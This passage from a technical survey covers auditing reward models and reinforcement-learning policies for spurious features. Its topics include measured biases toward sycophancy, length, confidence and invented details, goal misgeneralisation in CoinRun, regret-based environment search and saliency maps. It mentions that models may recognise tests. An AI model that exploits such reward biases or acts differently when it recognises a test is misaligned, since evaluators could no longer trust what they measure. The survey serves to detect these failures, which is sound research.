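*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows that different annotators' choices can reveal which features matter, provided that no spurious feature influences all of them. If confident wording impresses every annotator, their choices cannot be used to distinguish confidence from quality.

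### How strongly current reward models respond

Questions with a known answer avoid this problem because the auditor can keep correctness fixed and change only the presentation. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models this way, four recent ones and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). Padding should not affect how often the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one. The DeBERTa model performed at chance on the unpadded answers but usually scored the correct one higher once it was padded, which is the familiar bias towards length. Several recent models, whose developers had trained them to avoid that bias, had the opposite one and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a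 long correct one. Fein and colleagues rewrote each answer only once, so other changes made during padding may account for part of the gap.

The confidence test adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer had this hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, although hedging a wrong answer is more honest.

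To test for agreement with the user, they added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so it should choose the user's answer 0% of the time when that answer is wrong and 100% when it is right.

| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Chose the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
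| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The first column shows that a wrong suggestion changes many choices. The second shows that agreement with the user doesn't always explain these changes. A model that only favoured the user's suggestion would score 100% in the second column, but the DeBERTa model switched away from 40% of its correct answers after the user endorsed them, so the suggestion seems to disrupt its scores more generally.

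The effect of an attribute also depends on the prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had three language models add and remove formatting in responses scored by Skywork-V2-8B (the same model as Skywork-Llama-8B). On a broad mixture of prompts, bold text added 0.39 to the score on average, emojis subtracted 2.20, and lists made almost no difference (0.02). When users asked for a how-to guide, lists added 2.30. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 91% predicted probability that people prefer the version with the list. This preference may well be appropriate for how-to guides, but a test on the broad mixture alone would have missed it.

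Another approach is to find natural pairs in which style and human preference conflict. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built such a test from people's choices between chatbot answers. Five reward models chose the human-preferred answer in 20% to 51% of pairs, averaging 33%. This shows that style can outweigh whatever led people to choose the other answer. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the test contains only conflicts. Even a reward model that weighted style according to how well it usually predicts human preference would do badly on these pairs.

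The same work gives some evidence that such biases affect the chatbots trained on these rewards. After correcting one reward model for several attributes at once, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained on it were less wordy and less sycophantic, with comparable quality ratings from another language model.

### Searching for unsuspected biases

All of these measurements start from an attribute that someone already suspected. Checking it requires one set of edits and one comparison. To find an unsuspected bias, an auditor has to test many candidate attributes, which produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every 100 harmless attributes will look like biases. If the search finds nothing, the right attribute may not have been among the candidates.

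Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy gave a language model responses with their scores and had it suggest attributes that the high-scoring ones shared. Other language models then edited responses to add or remove each attribute. An attribute counted as a bias if it raised the reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising attributes, generated variations of them and repeated the process.

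This search found a bias that few people would have thought to test for. One sampled response contained a typo, so the search tested spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40. Repeated words, a variation on this, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces between words then raised it by 0.91, and the search settled on triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 although the judge almost never preferred them. The search also led to a more worrying bias, in which adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 on average when users asked about events that had never happened.

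Wang and colleagues confirmed 10 of the 17 candidate biases that survived the search when they tested them on unseen prompts. Thirteen still increased the reward and the judge still disfavored 12, so several candidates failed because the judge did not clearly disfavor them. Some confirmed biases are also debatable. One is suggesting a mental health professional to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. A language model's judgments are inexpensive, but they are weaker evidence than those of Bharadwaj and colleagues' human panels.

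To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known biases, such as a bonus for bulleted lists, and checked whether the first step proposed them. This step worked best when some sampled responses had the attribute and others did not. If an attribute is rare in the samples, the proposer has few examples to work from, but a policy optimised against the reward may still learn to produce it later. The detection rates are rough because each condition had only ten runs.

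*UNMASK* takes more care to separate a correlation in the data from a model's use of it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, designed it for text classifiers, and it has four main steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface cues. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The programs run on the labelled data. A cue survives if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back.
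3. The classifier receives examples in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. A cue survives if the classifier predicts that label there more often than when the cue is absent.
4. One language model edits the cue out of the text, the program confirms that it has gone, and a second language model checks that the right label is unchanged. *UNMASK* keeps the cue if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

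Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Ten cues passed the second step, including known ones such as shared words and negation. The later steps confirmed nine of them for a classifier based on BERT but only six for one based on RoBERTa, a stronger model. One cue, a first sentence with "always" or "every" followed by a second with "never" or "no", multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but the tests did not show that either classifier used it.

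Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a control on film reviews, where words like "wonderful" predict a positive label because they express it. The edits confirmed none of the 13 testable cues. They consider this the correct result, but it may partly reflect redundancy. The edited review has to remain positive, so it still contains other positive wording, which the classifier can use even if it had also used the removed word. By contrast, when several cues occur together, *UNMASK* removes them together by default, which can overstate the effect of each one.

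*UNMASK* has so far identified only cues that reward models might rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava ran its proposal and statistical steps on RewardBench 2 but did not test a reward model. They found, for example, that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the label on safety prompts. But refusing may be the right answer to many of those prompts, and they did not use edits to test whether any reward model relies on the apology. On the subset about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical step. That subset may still contain predictive cues, because a short program cannot express cues such as tone or topic.

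*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. Given a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response to the same prompt, this explainer proposes behaviours that might account for the gap, such as "restates the question first". A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

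On new pairs, the best explainer for each of three reward models passed both tests 41% to 48% of the time, so more than half of the explanations still failed. GPT-4o without this training passed 35% to 38% of the time, and edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass about 25% of the time.

Some proposed behaviours that pass the test are probably wrong explanations of the score too. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed behaviour was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and suggested that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but this also supplied a clear, correct answer, which could explain the whole rise. Adding something tends to improve a poor response and removing something tends to damage a good one, so a two-way test can pass for reasons unrelated to the proposed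 behaviour. Comparing each edit with a second rewrite, as RATE does, would remove some of this error, but not the effect of a correction that is added and removed along with the behaviour.

He and colleagues used 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six suspected biases, including padding, repeating the user's context and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They then trained the model on pairs in which the worse response had these features. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 points of the gain are evidence that the suspected biases were real.

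Other methods can suggest features to test. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a system to summarise a reward model as a readable list of criteria. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten open-weight reward models differed along several dimensions of human values. They attribute these differences to biases inherited from pretraining, which suggests that an auditor should look for features to test in the underlying language model as well as in the preference data.

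### Reward models that score video

The same definition of an average effect applies to reward models that score video of a robot, but the attributes are different. The score should depend on the state of the task, but it might instead depend on elapsed time, the position of the hand, the viewpoint or the background.

A perturbation test can check, for example, whether a progress model's score depends on elapsed time. Suppose a robot opens a drawer in ten seconds, and the score rises from 0 to 1. The auditor makes a second clip in which the robot stops at five seconds, with the drawer half open, and waits. The score should stay near 0.5 if it depends on the drawer's position, but will continue to 1 if it depends on elapsed time. To test for dependence on hand position, the auditor can have the robot move its hand through the whole opening motion without touching the handle. To test for dependence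 on viewpoint, the auditor can film the same run with two cameras, and to test for dependence on background, change the cloth behind the cabinet.

Liang and colleagues found that many evaluators track elapsed time, but their evidence comes from natural runs, which differ in more than time. Measuring the effect of time alone would require a paired edit. Hwang and colleagues' colour swap changed only one attribute, but neither result shows how much hand position, viewpoint or background contributes to a score.

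Editing video with software brings back the rewriting error, because generating a new background may also alter shadows or blur the edge of the gripper. Double editing could help here too. The auditor would replace the background, use the same software to restore the original, and compare the two edited clips with each other instead of with the recording.

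## Held-out environments that separate the intended goal from its correlates

Perturbed robot benchmarks mostly keep the task fixed and change the scene. To find out which goal a policy pursues, an auditor can instead run it in a distinguishing environment, where the intended goal and a suspected spurious objective require different behaviour.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact version. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$ under the true reward $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the spurious one. The environment distinguishes them by a margin $C$ if some policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal under $\tilde R$ satisfies

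$$\max_{\pi} V^R(\pi;\theta) - V^R(\tilde\pi;\theta) > C.$$

An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under $\tilde R$ is also optimal under $R$. Suppose the intended objective is for a simulated mouse to reach some cheese, and the spurious objective is to reach the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese usually makes the maze distinguishing, but not if the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner will still reach it.

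### CoinRun

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many different levels as needed.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. The researchers call this behaviour goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something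 other than the training reward.

An auditor needs to know how often an agent would succeed by accident before interpreting its success rate. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A character running right often hits the coin by accident, and the small difference between the agents could come from avoiding monsters and lava. The 59.13% alone would have misleadingly suggested that the agent had partly learned the goal.

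Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents coped with coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. The remedy is less reliable in other environments. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right of a maze, the agents kept using location as a cue until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

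Placing the coin at random rules out "get the coin" as the agents' goal, but doesn't show what they pursue instead. Every level has a wall at its right-hand end, so "move right" and "go to the wall" still predict the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it, which supports "move right".

By contrast, the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future return and helps train the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An auditor who studied only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

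### A formal test for a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. They compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. In one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward $R$. In the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions without any goal. Averaging over possible rewards and possible rules gives

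$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability assigned to each reward or rule beforehand. The policy has misgeneralised its goal if its true return is low and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{device}}$.

They tested this on paths through a 20 × 20 grid, which they generated so that they would know the right answer. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

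| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders randomly unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly identified the path that showed a loss of skill. But the list of possible goals included every accessible square, even the usual place. Nobody can write such a list for a household robot, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

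A more practical check is whether one alternative goal predicts the failures in detail. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. An agent that had merely lost its skill would be unlikely to fail this way.

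### Why many environments can show less than one

A developer might argue as follows:

1. The policy behaved well in each of $n$ varied environments.
2. A policy with any other goal would have behaved badly in at least one of them.
3. So the policy has the intended goal.

Training environments can vary in many ways and still preserve the correlation between the intended goal and another feature. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels differed in layout, obstacles and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a policy that simply runs to the right does well in every level.

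A mismatched test is much better at distinguishing the two braking policies. Let $x$ again stand for the obstacle and $z$ for the brake light, and suppose each policy follows its rule 99% of the time. Frames in which $x=z$ don't change the odds between "brake if $x$" and "brake if $z$", however many there are. In a single frame with an obstacle and no light, the $x$ policy brakes with probability 0.99 and the $z$ policy with probability 0.01, so if the car brakes, the odds in favour of $x$ rise by a factor of 99.

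One mismatched frame does not rule out everything else, because "brake if $x$ or $z$" brakes there too. The opposite mismatch is also necessary.

| Policy | Obstacle, no light | Light, no obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| brake if $x$ | brakes | does not brake |
| brake if $z$ | does not brake | brakes |
| brake if $x$ or $z$ | brakes | brakes |
| brake if $x$ and $z$ | does not brake | does not brake |

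Together the two frames separate all four policies, which no number of matched frames can do.

Some mismatched environments are more informative than others. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin gets it in 95% of levels with random coins, and one that runs right gets it in 55%. Each coin collected multiplies the odds that an agent is seeking the coin by only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, whereas each coin missed divides them by 0.45/0.05, or nine. Putting the coin on a side branch, where an agent running right would hardly ever touch it, would make each success much stronger evidence of coin-seeking.

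Enough random variation will eventually separate the intended goal from its correlates only if the process that generates the environments can produce levels where they differ, and CoinRun's original level generator could not. Even when it can, an average over all levels may hide the policy's failures. If only one level in a thousand separates the goal from its correlates, a policy with the wrong goal can still succeed in 99.9% of levels, so the auditor should score the separating levels on their own. The test is also informative only if the policy behaves in it as it would in use, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

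### What a free choice of environments can identify

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin and Singh, examines how much a well-chosen set of environments could reveal in principle about an agent's reward. It separates two kinds of ambiguity between rewards. Representational unidentifiability is harmless, because doubling all rewards, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an optimal agent does. Experimental unidentifiability is harmful, because two rewards that the environments so far have not distinguished would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

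Their procedure for removing the harmful part assumes that each state has a fixed reward and that the experimenter can decide where every action leads:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
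2. Set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1. For every other state $s$, let the agent either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. Taking the gamble shows that $R(s) \le 1-\alpha$, and staying shows that $R(s) \ge 1-\alpha$.
3. Adjust $\alpha$ for each state and repeat, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

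With 1,000 states and a permitted error of 0.01, this takes about ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles, or 27 in total. In general the number grows as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and error $\varepsilon$.

The procedure requires the agent to act optimally for one fixed reward in every environment, including new ones. A trained network may not do this, since it can get stuck in an unfamiliar maze whatever its goal. The experimenter must know the dynamics and observe the agent's choice in every state. The states must also distinguish the features being tested. If "at the coin at the right-hand end" is a single state, the procedure can find that state's value but not whether the coin or the position matters.

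In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) replace strict optimality with entropy regularisation, which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable. The agent's choices then show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. Observing the agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

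Experimenters can rarely control where every action leads, so Amin and Singh simulated one who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, the largest error in the inferred reward of any square was 0.27. With random mazes, the error stopped improving and was 0.97 at best. With a single maze, it was above 5.

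### Preferences between pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave trained networks a similar series of paired choices. Their agents learned to reach an object in an 8 × 8 maze. Each of the twelve possible objects was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 then trained on a second, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 environments containing two objects, some with colours or shapes the agent had never encountered. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first.

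To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object an Elo score and predicted choices from the differences between scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This figure covers nearly 300 agents because it includes others that trained with distractors. So the agents had fairly stable preferences, although their training hadn't required any preference between unfamiliar objects.

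Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in agents trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent prefers evidently depends on the images and the network, so an auditor cannot assume that a result from one set-up holds in another.

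Agents also kept their preferences from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new feature. Testing an agent only on its latest task would miss the preferences it learned earlier.

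### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences without running the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers $w$ instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn each feature and how much they confuse it with others. The predicted probabilities of reaching object $a$, object $b$ or neither are proportional to $e^{v_a}$, $e^{v_b}$ and 1.

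The method simulates each training stage by adjusting $w$ to make the goal more likely to be chosen, until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. If an earlier stage has already raised the value of one of the goal's features, less remains to be learned. A simplified calculation illustrates this with a target value of 1.4 and approximate learning strengths from the fitted model (4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross). It ignores confusion between features and any initial preference, so each stage divides the value still needed to reach the target between the goal's two features in proportion to their strengths.

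| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

In the last row, red already supplies 0.79 of the required 1.4, so only 0.61 is left to divide between red and cross. The preference for crosses is less than half as strong as it would have been without the first stage, and the preference for diamonds does not change.

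The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Its average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence (0 for perfect predictions), was 0.151, against 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. The error was 0.153 on training histories held back from fitting, so the model barely overfitted. Ignoring the first stage raised the error from 0.151 to 0.204, so early training matters, but ignoring only the order of the stages raised it to 0.153. On the data used for fitting, the model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or in 79.03% when Brown and Young disregarded episodes that ended at neither object.

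This is a useful way to choose which environments to test first, but weaker evidence about any individual policy, because Brown and Young used one network design and a single random seed per agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed in maze experiments that changing only the seed can reverse an agent's preference.

### Making the game easier

A lower score in a new environment may only reflect that the environment is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier for people. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. One change freezes that paddle whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. With this change, agents trained with the DQN algorithm went from winning by 19 points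 to losing by 15, while the winning margin of agents trained with IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6.

One study compared people and agents on 15 games and one variant of each. After a few minutes' practice on the original games, people improved on 13 of the variants. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score on 10 of the variants.

These drops do not all indicate a wrong goal. The DQN agents in Pong relied on a spurious feature, but they may still have been trying to return the ball. In Boxing, agents trained with PPO, a third algorithm, scored −1 instead of 99 when their boxer was recolored red, probably because the network could no longer distinguish it from the opponent.

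The result for Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player, a mother kangaroo, has to reach her joey while monkeys attack. When the monkeys and their coconuts were removed, the PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0. Some of the drop was inevitable, because the agents could no longer earn points by punching monkeys. But they could still earn points by reaching the joey or collecting fruit, and a score of 0 means they did neither. They may have learned to fight monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, or the emptier screen may have disrupted their behavior. A record of where the agents went might distinguish between these explanations, but the score alone can't.

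### Searching for rare environments

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an automatic alternative that searches for environments where the policy has high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible true return and the return the policy earns. A policy that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the search should find those mazes even if nobody suspected that the corner mattered.

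Ordinary training maximises the average return, which gives rare mazes little weight. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and one maze in a thousand is distinguishing, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.001. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that finds the optimum only to within some tolerance may produce a policy that pursues the spurious objective whenever the share of distinguishing environments is no larger than that tolerance. Minimax-regret training minimises the *largest* regret in any available environment, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on this measure gets a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however the mixture of environments changes in deployment.

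The training program stores high-regret mazes and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also edits stored mazes to create similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods on three tasks, with the share of distinguishing mazes ranging from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% on two tasks and about 1% on the third. ACCEL produced the intended goal at every share tested.

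That result relied on an exact calculation of the best possible return in each maze, which is rarely available. The practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved there. On a task with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well in a distinguishing maze by chance, so this substitute underestimated the agent's regret, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the original distribution contained no distinguishing mazes, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

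An auditor could run the same search on a finished policy, looking for high-regret environments without training on them, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it only as a training method. As they point out, either use requires a reward that is reliable in the rare environments. A reward model learned from mazes with the cheese always in the corner may give a high score for reaching the corner. A policy that goes there would then have almost no measured regret, and the search would miss the mazes that could show it is seeking the corner instead of the cheese.

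## Saliency maps and feature attribution

An auditor needs a suspicion to test when building a distinguishing environment, and a trustworthy reward to search for such an environment automatically. Attribution methods need neither. Given a trained model and one input, they score how much each input feature contributed to the output. A saliency map displays these scores over an image. In a driving policy's map, an auditor might notice high scores on the dashboard, which nobody had thought to test. But the methods define "contributed" differently, and some definitions are poorly suited to finding which features the model depends on.

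### Four definitions

Let $f$ be the output to explain, $x$ the actual input with $p$ features, and $b$ a baseline input, such as a black image or the average of the training data.

Gradient saliency is the rate at which the output changes with feature $j$:

$$G_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

Occlusion replaces the feature with its baseline value, or blurs that patch of the image, and records the change in output:

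$$O_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ replaced by } b_j).$$

Integrated gradients moves the whole input in a straight line from baseline to actual values and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Shapley values come from game theory. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is the average change in output when its turn comes. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ have their actual values, then

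$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The four methods can disagree even on simple functions. In this example, a braking score has two inputs, the obstacle $x$ and the brake light $z$, both equal to 1 and both with a baseline of 0. The function $x + z - xz$ is a smooth version of "brake if $x$ or $z$", and $xz^2$ is a smooth version of "brake if $x$ and $z$". Each cell gives the obstacle's attribution and then the light's.

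| Function | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + z - xz$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $xz^2$ | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the first row, occlusion gives the light a score of 0 because the obstacle alone keeps the output at 1. The Shapley value is 1/2 because switching on the light raises the output by 1 if it comes before the obstacle and by 0 if it comes after it, and the Shapley value averages the two. Integrated gradients also gives 1/2, which is the integral of $1-\alpha$, the gradient with respect to $z$ at each point on the path.

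The disagreement in the second row is stranger, because $xz^2$ and $xz$ are the same function if the inputs are only ever 0 or 1. Yet integrated gradients would give $xz$ different scores, 1/2 and 1/2. The difference comes entirely from input values between 0 and 1, such as a half-lit brake light, which never occur.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A gradient takes one backward pass through the network. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a language reward model's score among the tokens of a text, and notes that the exact calculation for $k$ tokens takes $2^k$ operations. For twenty tokens, that is about a million operations, so practical programs use a sample of the subsets of the tokens.

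### How a map exposed a wrong reward

Michaud and colleagues applied gradients and occlusion to reward models fitted directly to the true reward, without human labels that could have introduced errors. Using a gradient map, they found that their grid-world model had learned to base its output on whether a goal square was visible instead of whether the agent had reached one.

The true rule needs both the frame before the move, $s$, which shows where the goal is, and the frame after it, $s'$, which shows whether the agent now covers that square. The saliency map showed far larger gradients for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$. A model that ignores $s$ cannot be applying the true rule, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that its output depended on whether a goal was visible in $s'$. They confirmed this with transitions made by hand. With the goal removed, the model output nearly 1 when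 the correct output was 0. With many goals, it output a large negative number when the correct output was 1.

In their second case, Michaud and colleagues blurred one patch of the screen at a time in Atari games and recorded the change in predicted reward. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, while the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest's display changes in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits, without being able to identify them. Breakout's display changes one frame too late to be useful. When the score was removed from both games, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier, as the maps had suggested.

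The noise did less harm to policies than one might expect. With the score on screen, a Seaquest policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 712, against 1,746 for a policy trained on the true reward. Without the score, the figures were 540 and 934. The learned reward produced a much worse policy in both cases, but removing the score, the feature it relied on most, did not widen the gap. The grid-world model's distorted outputs in the two-goal world were similarly harmless.

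Feature attribution is poorly suited to reward functions because it treats all changes in output alike, whether or not they affect the optimal policy. Multiplying a reward by ten makes every gradient ten times larger but doesn't change the optimal policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but change the policy a great deal. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps detect major faults, but also many differences that don't matter.

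### Claims about game-playing agents

Most published saliency maps in reinforcement learning concern policies, and researchers have tested few of the conclusions they drew from them. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of those, the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, researchers changed something in the image and observed the response.

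Some of the claims were untestable as worded. One paper had said that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would count against that. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

> {concept $X$} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation $R$}, resulting in {behaviour $B$}.

A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks so that it can bounce along the top and destroy many more. In some frames, the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. In the fixed form, the claim is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If the agent recognises tunnels, the bright region should follow the tunnel when an experimenter moves it.

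Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game whose state they could edit, and shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not reappear there. The saliency evidently depended on the tunnel's position, not only on its presence. This is good evidence against reading the map as tunnel recognition. It is weaker evidence about the agent's aiming, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

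In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues held the score constant, randomised it, reset it every few steps, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward over time, usually because the agent died early, so the agent depended on the displayed score. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with the loss of reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered but gave almost no indication of how much each change would reduce reward.

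In their third case, the viewer misread the saliency maps. Enemies close to the player seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching for danger. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, and moving enemies closer had practically no effect on their saliency.

Practice has changed slowly since then. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that researchers still typically make maps for one trained agent on a few frames and interpret them by eye. It identifies only two earlier studies that analysed such maps systematically.

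### Planted signals

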